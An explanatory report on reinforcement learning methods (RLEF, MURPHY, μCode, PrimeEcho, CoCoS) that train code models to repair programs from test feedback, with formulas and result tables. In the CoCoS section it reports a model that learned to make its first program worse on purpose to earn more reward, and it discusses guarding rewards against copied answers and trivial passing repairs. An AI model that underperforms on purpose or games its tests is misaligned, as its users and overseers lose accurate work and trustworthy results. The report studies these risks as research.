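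Researchers still use fixed sets of repairs to train agents that work on whole software projects. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) fine-tunes on 5,061 examples generated with Qwen3-Coder 30B, giving more weight to successful, unusual and short repair attempts. Some examples pair a correct edit with a wrong one at the same place in the code, so the model has to learn the difference between them. Others rely on an automatic verifier's judgement, so the set can include incorrect repairs.

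## How does reinforcement learning over several attempts work?

In reinforcement learning over several attempts, the model writes a full rollout of attempts and the system tests the final program. Training then makes every response in that rollout more or less likely, depending on the result. SCoRe did this with two attempts and no execution feedback. RLEF (reinforcement learning from execution feedback), by Gehring and colleagues, adds test output to the prompt between attempts. After this training, but not before it, Llama 3.1 models did clearly better with feedback than with the same number of fresh attempts.

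### An RLEF rollout

A rollout starts with a problem from CodeContests and a request for a Python program. The system runs the program on the problem's public tests. At least half of the evaluation problems have only one public test. If a test fails, the next prompt contains the failing input and the type of failure: a wrong output, a Python error, a timeout or running out of memory. All earlier programs and messages stay in the prompt. The model has up to three attempts, and then the system evaluates its last program on the hidden tests.

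In one published rollout, the trained 70B model needed all three attempts. The task was to find the largest remainder from dividing a by b, given two numbers l and r, where l ≤ b ≤ a ≤ r. When the range is wide enough, the first program prints half of r, rounded down, which is right only if r is odd. For l = 8 and r = 26 it printed 13, and the feedback gave the expected answer, 12. The second program tried every possible b, which was correct but far too slow for a range of a billion numbers, and the feedback reported a timeout. The third program did a single division, of r by either l or the first whole number above r/2, whichever is larger, and passed all the tests. Each rewrite fits the feedback before it, but a single chosen example doesn't show how often that happens.

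### The reward

The task reward has three parts:

- +1 at the end of the rollout if the last program passes all public and hidden tests
- −1 at the end if it fails any of them
- −0.2 for a response that contains no valid code

Any other response earns 0. Gehring and colleagues added the −0.2 penalty because in early experiments the model sometimes wrote invalid code in attempts before the last, where it would otherwise carry no direct penalty.

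They also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

r is the task reward, π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to its response, and ρ is the probability that the starting model assigns to the same response. The constant β is 0.05. The penalty also keeps the model's outputs varied.

Suppose training has made each token in a 300-token response 1.2 times as likely. The whole response is then 1.2³⁰⁰ times as likely, and the penalty would be 0.05 × 300 × log(1.2), or about 2.7, which is more than the reward for success. A penalty that grows with length like this would push the model towards short responses, so Gehring and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which amounts to averaging the logarithm over the tokens. This reduces the penalty in the example to about 0.009.

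### Working through one rollout

Suppose the model's first response contains no valid code, its second program fails a public test, and its third passes everything. The *return* from a turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end. RLEF uses PPO, so it subtracts a value function's estimate of the return from the actual return to get the advantage. The table below uses invented estimates and leaves out the drift penalty.

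| Turn | Result | Reward | Return | Estimated return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid code | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Fails a public test | 0 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | Passes all tests | +1 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.6 |

An estimate of −0.2 corresponds to a 40% chance of success, because 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. By the third turn the estimated chance has fallen to 20%, so success on that turn is more surprising and produces a larger advantage. If the third program had failed, the returns would have been −1.2, −1 and −1.

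The first response gets a positive advantage even though it contained no usable program, so this update makes that response more likely. The −0.2 penalty only reduces its advantage from 1.2 to 1.0. Training can discourage invalid code only across many rollouts, because rollouts that waste an attempt fail more often and also lose the 0.2.

RLEF doesn't discount later rewards, so success on the third attempt earns the same reward as success on the first. A program that passes the public tests but fails a hidden one ends the rollout with a reward of −1, and the model can't use any remaining attempts.

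### Tokens, turns and two sets of tests

The policy works on tokens because training can adjust token probabilities. The value function instead makes one estimate per turn. It starts as a copy of the language model, with a new output layer that produces a number. It reads the prompt just before the response begins, and every token in the response gets the same advantage.

The reward and feedback arrive only after the model finishes a response, so all the tokens in that response have the same return. If the value function made a new estimate at every token, the tokens' advantages would differ only because its estimates changed. Gehring and colleagues chose the mixed design because it worked best in early experiments. After training with a separate estimate for each token, the 8B model solved 13.7% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% with one estimate per turn.

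Using separate hidden tests for the reward guards against copied answers and saves the time of running a full set of tests after every attempt during training. Once the model is trained, running more tests can be worth the time. When the feedback covered 20 tests, including hidden ones, the 70B model's score rose from 38.0% to 41.2%. The 8B model's score fell from 16.0% to 14.4%, even though the prompt now contained some of the answers that the scoring checked.

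### Results on CodeContests

Each training cycle collected 1,024 rollouts and made four updates of 256 rollouts each. The 8B model went through 12,000 updates, or about 3 million rollouts, and the 70B model through 8,000, or about 2 million. A run took about 20 hours, on 288 GPUs for the 8B model and 2,304 for the 70B model. More than half of the GPUs only generated rollouts.

The next table shows the percentage of the 165 test problems that each model solved with up to three programs per problem. It includes a control model trained with the same reinforcement learning, but on single attempts with no feedback in the prompt.

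| Model | Training | Three fresh attempts | Up to three turns with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single attempts | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RLEF | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Single attempts | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, feedback did slightly worse than fresh attempts for the 8B model and slightly better for the 70B model. After RLEF, feedback was ahead by 6.5 points for the 8B model and 9.8 points for the 70B model. This is much stronger evidence for feedback at an equal budget than the experiments on models without such training, where the two methods were usually close. GPT-4o, which had no RLEF training, scored 25.3% with fresh attempts and 24.3% with feedback.

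The 70B model also became better at writing programs without feedback, which accounts for about a third of its total gain. The 8B model became slightly worse at this, so its whole gain depended on getting feedback over several attempts.

Anchoring probably explains part of the difference. The untrained models often repeated the same program even after a message told them it was wrong, while the trained models made larger changes. More varied attempts could raise the score even if the model ignored the messages. Gehring and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing the feedback with messages from unrelated problems, which made repairs less successful.

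Some of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks with a different feedback format. With feedback, the 70B model's score rose from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+ and from 70.2% to 72.2% on MBPP+. On HumanEval+, however, it scored 1.8 points higher with feedback than with fresh attempts both before and after training, so the whole gain came from writing better programs in general. The 8B model did learn to benefit from feedback on HumanEval+. Before training, it scored 1.4 points lower with feedback than with fresh attempts, and after training it scored 2.0 points higher.

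The main CodeContests figures are the same in the first preprint and its revision, but the 70B result is somewhat uncertain because the results table gives 40.1% and the text twice gives 38.0% for what appears to be the same test. The revision changed the number of discarded training problems from 115 to 669 and corrected a formula for the advantage that had left out rewards from later turns. In the abstract of the ICML 2025 version, Gehring and colleagues call the results better than previous work, but no longer state of the art. Their ICML summary limits the claim to top performance relative to model size and mentions that separate work on reasoning had also brought large gains.

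### Other ways to teach the same skill

Gehring and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour without multi-turn reinforcement learning. These are the percentages of test problems solved with up to three programs:

| Method | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.5 | 27.5 |
| Few-shot prompting | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on successful rollouts | 10.0 | 27.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 10.9 | 32.9 |
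| Single attempts plus a separate repair model | 12.6 | not tested |
| RLEF | 16.0 | 40.1 |

Few-shot prompting with successful rollouts as examples made both models worse. For fine-tuning, the untrained 70B model produced 100 rollouts for each training problem, and the researchers kept the 313,639 that ended in a correct program. Training on the final programs in these rollouts didn't improve results on the test problems. Unlike RLEF, this fine-tuning used a fixed set of rollouts generated before training and never showed the model which responses to avoid. It is unclear from this experiment which difference mattered more.

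The separate repair model followed the design of the older CodeRL. The researchers collected 1.48 million programs that had failed public tests during single-attempt training. They paired each one with a randomly chosen correct solution to the same problem and fine-tuned another copy of the 8B model on the pairs. Adding this repair model raised the score from 10.9% to 12.6%, which closed about a third of the gap to RLEF. RLEF also needs only one model to both write and repair programs.

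Single-attempt training raised the 70B model's score with feedback by 5.4 points, even though the model had never been trained with feedback. Its score on fresh attempts rose by 1.4 points. Better programming therefore seems to improve a large model's repair skill somewhat, but training with feedback added another 7.2 points.

### Larger budgets

RLEF helps less when the model can generate many programs per problem. With 100 programs, of which the system submits ten, the 70B model solved 50.3% of the test problems before training and 54.5% after it, a relative gain of 8%. With three programs, the relative gain was 46%. For the 8B model, the relative gain was 52% with three programs and 16% with 100.

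Gehring and colleagues think that reinforcement learning made the outputs less diverse, as earlier research had found. If so, a hundred samples from the trained model contain fewer different ideas than a hundred from the original. The 70B model also solves half of the problems with this budget before reinforcement learning, so the remaining problems are harder.

The models can use more turns than they had in training. When the researchers divided the same budget into rollouts of different lengths, the trained models did better with limits of three, five or ten turns than with fresh attempts. Five turns worked best, and ten brought no further benefit. Before training, the 8B model had mostly done best with fresh attempts.

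Even with the small budget, the model beat earlier systems that relied on elaborate prompts. AlphaCodium, which combines GPT-4 with generated tests and several stages of repair, solved 29% of the same test problems by submitting five programs out of 100.

### Later versions of the loop

Some later researchers kept this setting and changed one part. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) gives the model two attempts at hard Python problems, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The same tests seem to supply both the feedback and the reward, so this version lacks RLEF's protection against copied answers. *MURPHY* (2025) extends GRPO, which needs no value function, to a tree of attempts.

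In Self-RLEF, a method from *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), the model supplies its own feedback. It writes a program, predicts the program's output for each test input, and then either submits or fixes the program. Training starts with real outputs and can later switch to predicted ones, which may be wrong.

The loop is much slower for some kinds of code. A Python contest program is quick to check, but each attempt at a program for a graphics processor must be compiled and run on the hardware. *LEAP* therefore reduces the number of rollouts that continue to later turns.

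Meta, where Gehring and colleagues developed RLEF, trained a 32-billion-parameter model differently in *CWM* (2025). Its contest environment can give feedback and allow further attempts, but the main training run allowed only one attempt of up to 64,000 tokens, including both reasoning and answer. Execution feedback came mainly from environments in which the model decides when to run code. In one, it writes and runs its own tests before submitting a contest program. In another, it works on a software project for up to 128 steps, and hidden tests check the result.

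A step in such an environment is a single action, like opening a file or running a command, so a complete solution can take dozens of steps. The model is then an *agent* and has to find its own feedback instead of receiving a message after each finished program.

### Training in execution environments

Developers of recent coding models mostly describe this agent form of training. OpenAI (2025) says it trained codex-1, a version of its o3 model, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, which taught it to run tests repeatedly until they passed. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Its developers built about 800,000 tasks with executable tests for the wider training programme. During reinforcement learning on software projects, the model's average run grew from 50 steps to 130.

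These systems usually keep RLEF's separation between what the agent sees and what earns the reward. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the environment uploads the tests only after the agent has finished, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. In *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service for production training runs, the trainer also applies the agent's code changes to a fresh copy of the project before running the tests, so nothing else the agent did to its own copy can affect the result.

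Other developers add to the final reward. Qwen3-Coder-Next loses reward if it exceeds the step limit, and the penalty for a badly formatted tool call applies only to that call's tokens. This is more precise than RLEF's −0.2 penalty, which lowers the advantage of every token in the response. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a full task score only if the agent fixes the fault without breaking any existing behaviour that the tests check. A failed run can still receive partial reward for finding the relevant files or passing some of the tests. KAT-Coder also keeps PPO and a value function, which can receive the test results during training, although the agent cannot.

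RLEF makes an extra attempt free, but a long run costs users time and money. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the code-editor company Cursor, describes a penalty for length:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The input x combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, and the constants k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first 3 units of effort add 2 to the penalty, while going from 99 to 102 units adds only about 0.3. The penalty therefore pushes the model strongly to finish easy tasks quickly but only weakly to cut a long task short.

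Composer 2's developers also looked for the loss of diversity that Gehring and colleagues suspected. On held-out tasks, both the average score and the best score among several samples rose during training. This suggests that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve. RLEF's scores with 100 programs also rose, but by less.

*SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that training with a pass-or-fail reward raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on real software issues in several languages from about 32% to a peak of 42%. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.7 Code on only 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of target checks that the agent's work passed, or zero if the agent broke existing behaviour. The model improved on five independent sets of tasks, including three released after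 the researchers had collected the training data.

Such gains come from all of the training, including practice at searching projects, planning and using tools, so they don't measure how much the model learned from the content of test output. That effect is easier to isolate in a small loop like RLEF's.

Faults in the environment can also corrupt the reward. In an early check of KAT-Coder's training, about 16% of runs contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent works. On 6 to 7% of samples, a bug in the system settings made the tests return the wrong verdict, so the agent could lose reward for correct work or gain it for a failure. The team had first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. Fixing the sandbox reduced the error rate to below 2% and made training collapses about a tenth as frequent. *Rufus-Air*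 removes runs affected by such faults before calculating the group's average reward, so that a fault doesn't count as a failed attempt.

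## Which attempt should get the credit when a later one succeeds?

When a later attempt succeeds, the final reward is the same whether the failed first program helped by exposing an error or wasted a turn. In experiments on small models, passing rewards back through a tree of attempts worked better than giving every attempt the same reward, but in most tests the gain already appeared in the first program.

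Two rollouts on the `has_close` task can both succeed on the second program. In one, the first program compares only neighbours, the feedback shows that [1, 5, 1.2] should return True, and the second program sorts the list. In the other, the first program leaves out a colon, Python reports a syntax error, and the second program happens to sort the list. Only the failure in the first rollout revealed anything about the algorithm, so that failed attempt deserves more credit. But if each attempt takes time, even a useful failure is worse than a correct first program, so a training method also needs a rule for how much a late success is worth.

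### Plain multi-turn GRPO

Plain multi-turn GRPO ignores these differences. The model samples a group of rollouts for the same problem, and each one continues until a program passes or the turns run out. The result of the last program becomes the reward for the whole rollout, so every attempt in it gets the same advantage. Here is an invented group of four:

| Rollout | First program | Second program | Reward | Advantage for every attempt |
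|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes | Not needed | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Compares only neighbours | Passes | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Compares only neighbours | Fails | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Leaves out a colon | Fails | 0 | −1 |

Rollouts 2 and 3 start with the same program, but the update makes that program more likely in one case and less likely in the other, depending only on whether the second attempt worked.

*MURPHY*, which uses this method as a baseline, criticizes it for treating informative and uninformative failures alike when they lead to the same result. This is true within any single group, but over many groups, a first program that often leads to a successful repair gets more credit on average than one that rarely does. The signal is therefore noisy but not systematically wrong, and the model needs many rollouts to learn from it.

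Repairs also get a noisy signal. GRPO compares the second program in rollout 2 with the results of all four rollouts, including one that never needed a repair. Comparing it with other repairs of the same failed program would show more clearly whether it was a good repair.

### MURPHY's tree of attempts

MURPHY makes that comparison by building a tree of programs. The model first writes eight programs for a problem. If a program fails any test, the model uses the program and its feedback to write eight repairs, so a two-turn tree has up to 8 + 64 = 72 programs. A program's own reward is the share of tests it passes. The same tests supply the feedback, so training lacks RLEF's protection against copied answers, although the final evaluation uses hidden tests.

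MURPHY then works backward from the last turn and adjusts the reward of each failed program according to its repairs. It has two rules for this. The maximum rule, MARS, uses the program's own reward or the best adjusted reward among its repairs, whichever is higher:

MARS = max(own reward, best repair)

The mean rule, MERS, combines the program's own reward with the average of its repairs:

MERS = (own reward + γ × average repair) / Z

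The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. In a two-turn tree, Z is 2 for a failed first program, so its adjusted reward stays on the same scale as a finished program's.

Suppose a failed program has a reward of 0.4 and two repairs that score 1 and 0. MARS gives the failed program max(0.4, 1) = 1. MERS gives it (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.45 with γ = 1, and 0.425 with γ = 0.9.

GRPO then compares each program only with others written from the same prompt. In the next table, B is the program from the example, A passed immediately, and C received the same reward as B but was never successfully repaired. MERS uses γ = 1.

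| First program | Own reward | Repairs | MARS reward | MARS advantage | MERS reward | MERS advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | None | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.35 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 and 0 | 0.4 | −1.41 | 0.2 | −1.05 |

Without any adjustment, B and C would both get an advantage of −0.71. Both rules favour B over C, but only MARS makes B more likely, and it does so by as much as it does for the program that was right the first time. B's two repairs form their own group, with advantages of +1 and −1. C's repairs scored the same as each other, so they provide no learning signal.

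MARS gives a failed program full credit if at least one of its repairs passes. If each of eight repairs has a 10% chance of passing, the failed program gets full credit 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), even though a user who asks for one repair would get a correct program only 10% of the time. If every failed program in a group has at least one passing repair, all the first programs get a reward of 1, and the model learns nothing about which of them was best.

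MERS avoids these problems but weakens the signal from rare successes. If one of eight repairs passed and the others scored zero, program B would get only 0.26. *MURPHY* attributes MARS's higher scores in its experiments to this dilution. With up to three attempts on HumanEval, Qwen3-1.7B scored 86.6% when trained with MARS and 85.6% with MERS. OLMo-2-7B scored 52.2% and 41.9%, so the choice of rule mattered far more for the weaker model.

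### MURPHY's gains by number of attempts

The experiments used three open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained on 1,000 programming problems. After training, the models wrote programs in a Reflexion loop with feedback from visible tests, and were scored on hidden tests. Plain multi-turn GRPO used 72 rollouts per problem, each with up to two programs, so its training budget was at least as large as MURPHY's.

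These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Training | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, up to 3 | MBPP, 1 attempt | MBPP, up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 37.2 | 46.0 | 19.9 | 29.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Plain multi-turn GRPO | 39.0 | 41.9 | 28.3 | 33.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | MURPHY | 45.5 | 52.2 | 29.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 74.2 | 80.1 | 43.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Plain multi-turn GRPO | 70.3 | 82.1 | 46.0 | 58.5 |
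| Qwen3-1.7B | MURPHY | 79.7 | 86.6 | 44.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 90.0 | 93.5 | 52.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Plain multi-turn GRPO | 89.0 | 93.8 | 51.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | MURPHY | 92.5 | 95.7 | 53.3 | 73.3 |

MURPHY had the highest score after three attempts in every case. Its largest reported lead over the best competing result was 6.2 points, for OLMo on HumanEval. That competing result came from the untrained model, because plain multi-turn GRPO had lowered OLMo's score after three attempts.

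A higher final score can come from better first programs rather than better repair. On HumanEval, the untrained OLMo gained 8.8 points between its first and third attempts, while the MURPHY-trained version gained 6.7, so MURPHY's advantage there came entirely from better first programs. The clearest improvement in repair was Qwen3-1.7B on MBPP, where the gain from later attempts rose from 10.5 points to 17.3.

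The comparison on LiveCodeBench is longer, with up to five attempts by Qwen3-4B, and also includes two other training methods. μCode replaces failed attempts with good ones, as explained below, and ReVeal rewards individual turns separately.

| Training | Medium, 1 attempt | Medium, up to 3 | Medium, up to 5 | Hard, 1 attempt | Hard, up to 3 | Hard, up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 58.4 | 61.7 | 10.8 | 16.2 | 19.2 |
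| Plain multi-turn GRPO | 47.9 | 59.5 | 60.6 | 11.1 | 18.3 | 19.1 |
| μCode | 52.8 | 61.2 | 63.2 | 12.0 | 18.1 | 20.1 |
| ReVeal | 46.5 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 11.4 | 18.1 | 19.1 |
| MURPHY | 51.1 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 14.3 | 21.3 | 24.3 |

On the medium problems, four further attempts added 16.4 points for the untrained model and 16.5 for MURPHY. But MURPHY had fewer failures left to fix, and they were probably harder. MURPHY's gain equals 34% of the problems it failed at first, compared with 30% for the untrained model. On the hard problems, the figures are 12% and 9%. So repair seems to have improved a little, but better first programs account for most of the difference between the models. None of these tests included blind resampling, so they don't show whether feedback helped more than simply sampling again.

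It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the credit rules, because MURPHY also differs from plain multi-turn GRPO in using most of its samples for repairs and comparing each repair with other repairs of the same program. A tree in which each program kept only its own reward would isolate the effect of the credit rules, but the experiments did not include one.

Deeper trees did not help: after three attempts, Qwen3-1.7B scored 83.9% on HumanEval and 62.2% on MBPP when trained with three turns, compared with 86.6% and 62.0% when trained with two. The number of programs also grows quickly with each turn. One remedy is to update the model only on the groups of repairs whose rewards vary most. This kept 40 of the 72 programs and lowered the scores by less than a point. Training steps took only 21% less time because the model still had to generate all 72 programs.

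### μCode: the same target for every history

μCode avoids dividing the credit. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, turn the problem into imitation:

1. The model writes multi-turn rollouts, and the system keeps every program along with its test results.
2. A second model, the *verifier*, learns from these results to score programs. It sees only the problem and one program, without the earlier attempts.
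3. For each problem, the verifier picks the program with the highest score from all the rollouts.
4. That program becomes the training target for every turn of every rollout on the problem, whatever came before.
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the original model on these targets, and the process runs a second time.

For `has_close`, the target would be the same sorting function at the start, after the neighbours-only program and after the syntax error. No failed attempt gets credit, because the model never learns to produce one. But the target doesn't depend on the feedback, so the model can ignore the message, as it can when the target is a reference solution.

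In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, targets chosen by the verifier worked better than programs known to be correct but chosen without it, even though the verifier can make mistakes.

### Is code generation "one-step recoverable"?

Jain and colleagues justify the method by arguing that code generation is "one-step recoverable", meaning that a solver can reach a correct program in a single turn from any point in a rollout. Their formal definition uses the advantage of an optimal policy:

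A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) ≤ 1

Here s is the state, meaning the problem and all earlier programs and feedback, and a is the next program. V\* is a perfect solver's expected reward from that state. Q\* is its expected reward from the same state if it must submit program a first.

V\* is the value of the best possible choice, so no program can beat it, and A\* is never above zero. A\* is therefore always below the upper bound of 1, and every task satisfies the definition, whether or not its mistakes are recoverable.

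A useful definition would limit how far A\* can fall below zero, which is how much reward one bad choice loses. The proof relies on the absolute size of A\*, which the stated bound doesn't limit. The proof still works for code because the solver earns a reward of 0 or 1 only once, so a bad choice can never lose more than 1. But that limit comes from the scale of the reward. Chess, with 1 for a win and 0 for any other result, meets the same condition, even though a player may be unable to recover from one blunder.

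The informal argument is stronger. A failed program doesn't change the problem, and the model can always write a completely new program. After a failure on any turn but the last, a perfect solver could therefore still succeed, having lost only a turn. The exception in μCode's setting is a wrong program that passes the public tests, because it ends the rollout and no later turn can correct it. Jain and colleagues make this more likely by using only one public test per problem.

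From the definition, they derive a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the perfect solver:

gap ≤ T × (ε + average regret)

T is the number of turns, and the average regret is an error that shrinks with more rounds of training. The limit grows in proportion to T, whereas in tasks with unrecoverable mistakes it can grow with T². But ε, the imitation error of the best model the training could produce, may be large for a small model on hard problems. With three turns and an ε of 0.4, the limit is at least 1.2, which is no constraint because the gap can never exceed 1.

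### Why a limited model may need the history

The theory also implies that a perfect solver doesn't need the history. Whether a program is correct depends on the problem, not on earlier attempts, so the solver could write the right program at once and would never see any feedback. No failed attempt could then be more useful than another, because the chance of success after each would be 100%.

A real model's chance of success can depend heavily on what is in the prompt. It may write a correct `has_close` in 30% of fresh attempts but in 60% after seeing the failing input [1, 5, 1.2]. This feedback may save the model from having to simulate the program, or it may fill a gap in the task description. For such a model, one failed attempt can be more useful than another, which is the assumption behind MURPHY. This assumption fits the finding by Gehring and colleagues that irrelevant feedback made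 repairs less successful.

μCode can still produce a model that uses the history, since its prompts include it. But its targets give the model little reason to do so, and the results are mixed. Jain and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on the 374 training problems of MBPP. They compared μCode with the untrained model and with fine-tuning on whole rollouts that ended in success. These are the percentages solved within three turns, with the model always choosing its most probable token:

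| Training | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Successful rollouts | 36.7 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| μCode | 37.9 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 57.9 |

At 8B, μCode gained 3.4 points on MBPP, the benchmark it trained on, and lost 2.5 points on HumanEval, which is about four problems.

The verifier can also help after training. At each turn, the model writes five programs, and the system picks one using the public test and the verifier's score. With this search, the 8B μCode model scored 68.8% on MBPP and 62.2% on HumanEval. The untrained 8B model, with its own verifier, scored 68.1% and 61.2%, so training the program writer made little difference. Most of the improvement on MBPP came from checking all five programs against the public test. For the untrained model, picking a program at random gave 59.3%, and using the public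 test alone raised that to 67.2%. Adding the verifier raised it by less than a point.

### Protecting the first attempt

A reward for eventual success can make a model careless on its first attempt. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, wanted to avoid this when training models with 9 and 27 billion parameters to write programs for graphics processors, where every extra attempt is slow. Their reward, PrimeEcho, depends mostly on the first program:

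R = α × first score + (1 − α) × best score + early bonus

The best score is the highest of up to three attempts, and α is 0.75. The bonus is largest for success on the first attempt, smaller on the second, and zero after that.

A program scores −1 if it doesn't compile or run, and at least 1 if it is correct, with more for speed. Without the speed bonus, a correct first program scores 1. A rollout that fails to compile and then succeeds scores 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5, and one that never compiles scores −1. The successful repair therefore shows that the first program was closer to working, but the rollout still scores much less than one that succeeded immediately.

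The update applies only to the first program's tokens. Later attempts help measure the first one's quality, but the model isn't trained to write them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up direct training in repair. They partly compensate with a separate method that stores problems that all eight samples failed. It occasionally gives the model one of these problems again, with a failed program and its error message, and trains on the whole repair.

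Without PrimeEcho, the share of benchmark tasks that the 27B model solved with at least one of eight samples fell from 93.2% to 88.4%, and the average share of correct samples fell from 88.6% to 83.5%. All eight samples were first attempts without feedback, so the comparison shows that PrimeEcho improves first programs but doesn't measure any loss of repair skill.

A simpler way to favour early success is to discount the reward, making it smaller the later success comes. A study on the programming language Dafny, covered later in this report, does this.

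### Rewarding improvement in small models

In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that rarely change their programs when asked to. Between attempts, the models received only a fixed request to revise, with no execution feedback. When Qwen2.5-1.5B's second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

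This anchoring caused SCoRe's first stage to fail when Cho and colleagues tried it on Qwen, and the reward fell to zero. That stage penalizes changes to the first attempt, so if the second attempt is nearly a copy of the first, the penalty keeps both from changing.

Their own method, CoCoS, adds up the changes in reward from one attempt to the next. For two attempts with rewards r₁ and r₂, the total is:

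R = γ × r₁ + (r₂ − r₁)

With their setting of γ = 0.5, this simplifies to r₂ − 0.5 × r₁. Two correct attempts earn 0.5, a failure followed by a success earns 1, two failures earn 0, and a success followed by a failure earns −0.5.

As with SCoRe's bonus, a model could therefore earn more reward by failing first on purpose, if it can fix its own failures often enough. On MBPP, the trained Qwen model kept 96% of its correct first programs correct and fixed 20% of its wrong ones. If every attempt is treated as simply right or wrong, a correct first program earned 0.46 on average and a wrong one earned 0.20, so failing on purpose would have lowered the model's reward. Failing first would earn more if the model could fix more than 46% of its failures, so the formula could become risky for a model that is better at repair.

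Other values of γ worked less well. With γ = 0, only the improvement counts, and the model learned to make its first program worse. With γ = 1, only the second attempt counts, and the model did not learn to correct itself. With γ = 2, the reward is the plain sum of both attempts' scores, and training became unstable. Cho and colleagues suggest that the sum doesn't show which attempt earned the reward.

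The rules give very different rewards for a late success. The next table shows each rule's reward for three outcomes over two attempts, where a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. It leaves out PrimeEcho's bonuses and assumes one repair per failed program.

| Rule | Passes first time | Fails, then passes | Fails twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-turn GRPO | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MARS | 1 | 1 | 0 |
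| MERS, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PrimeEcho | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| CoCoS | 0.5, if the second also passes | 1 | 0 |

After training with CoCoS, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 45.0% of MBPP on its first attempt and 54.2% on its second. Reinforcement learning on the second attempt alone, with the first held fixed, gave 46.4% and 48.6%. Part of CoCoS's gain came from rewarding each attempt by the share of tests it passed. With a pass-or-fail reward, the second attempt reached 51.2%.

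On HumanEval, which was not in the training data, the same model's score rose from 29.3% to 32.3%, a gain of about five problems. These gains cannot come from reading error messages, since there were none. In one published example, the model only changed the function's name to match the one in the tests.

### Penalizing repairs that break working code

A reward can also compare a repair directly with the program it replaces. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, use this approach to train a 7-billion-parameter model in a role they call the Fixer. The Fixer sees the problem, a failed program and one public test that the program fails. It earns a reward of 1 if its repair meets two conditions:

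- It passes that failing test.
- It still passes every public and hidden test that the old program passed.

Otherwise the reward is 0.

A repair to `has_close` that always returns True would pass the test on [1, 5, 1.2], but it would earn nothing because it fails on [1, 2, 3] with a limit of 0.5, where the old program correctly returned False. The sorting version passes both tests and earns 1. Because the reward depends on what changed between the two programs, the Fixer gets no credit for parts that already worked. The program being repaired gets no credit either, even if its failure was informative.

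Under this rule, a repair that passes five more tests but breaks one earns the same as a repair that does nothing. This could discourage the model from trying a new algorithm that is better but not yet fully correct, even though hard contest problems often need one.

In a second round of training, the Fixer starts from its own earlier repair and receives a new test written by the same model in another role. If its new repair breaks any test, the reward is still 0. Otherwise, the Fixer earns 0.1 for each newly passed hidden test, up to a total of 1, and another 1 if the program passes all the hidden tests.

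The complete system solved 34.7% of problems on average across four contest benchmarks. The same base model solved 13.4% with a single program and 14.6% when prompted to repair its failures. A version that only repeated the first-round Fixer solved 26.3%, so training on repairs appears to account for much of the gain. Tang and colleagues did not train a Fixer without the rule against breaking tests, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

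## Can the text of an error message train the model directly?

A model can learn from the text of an error message by scoring its own failed program a second time, with the message in the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote better programs on the first try than one trained with a pass-or-fail reward. It is unclear how much of the gain depends on the details in the message, and one small experiment on code found no benefit from those details.

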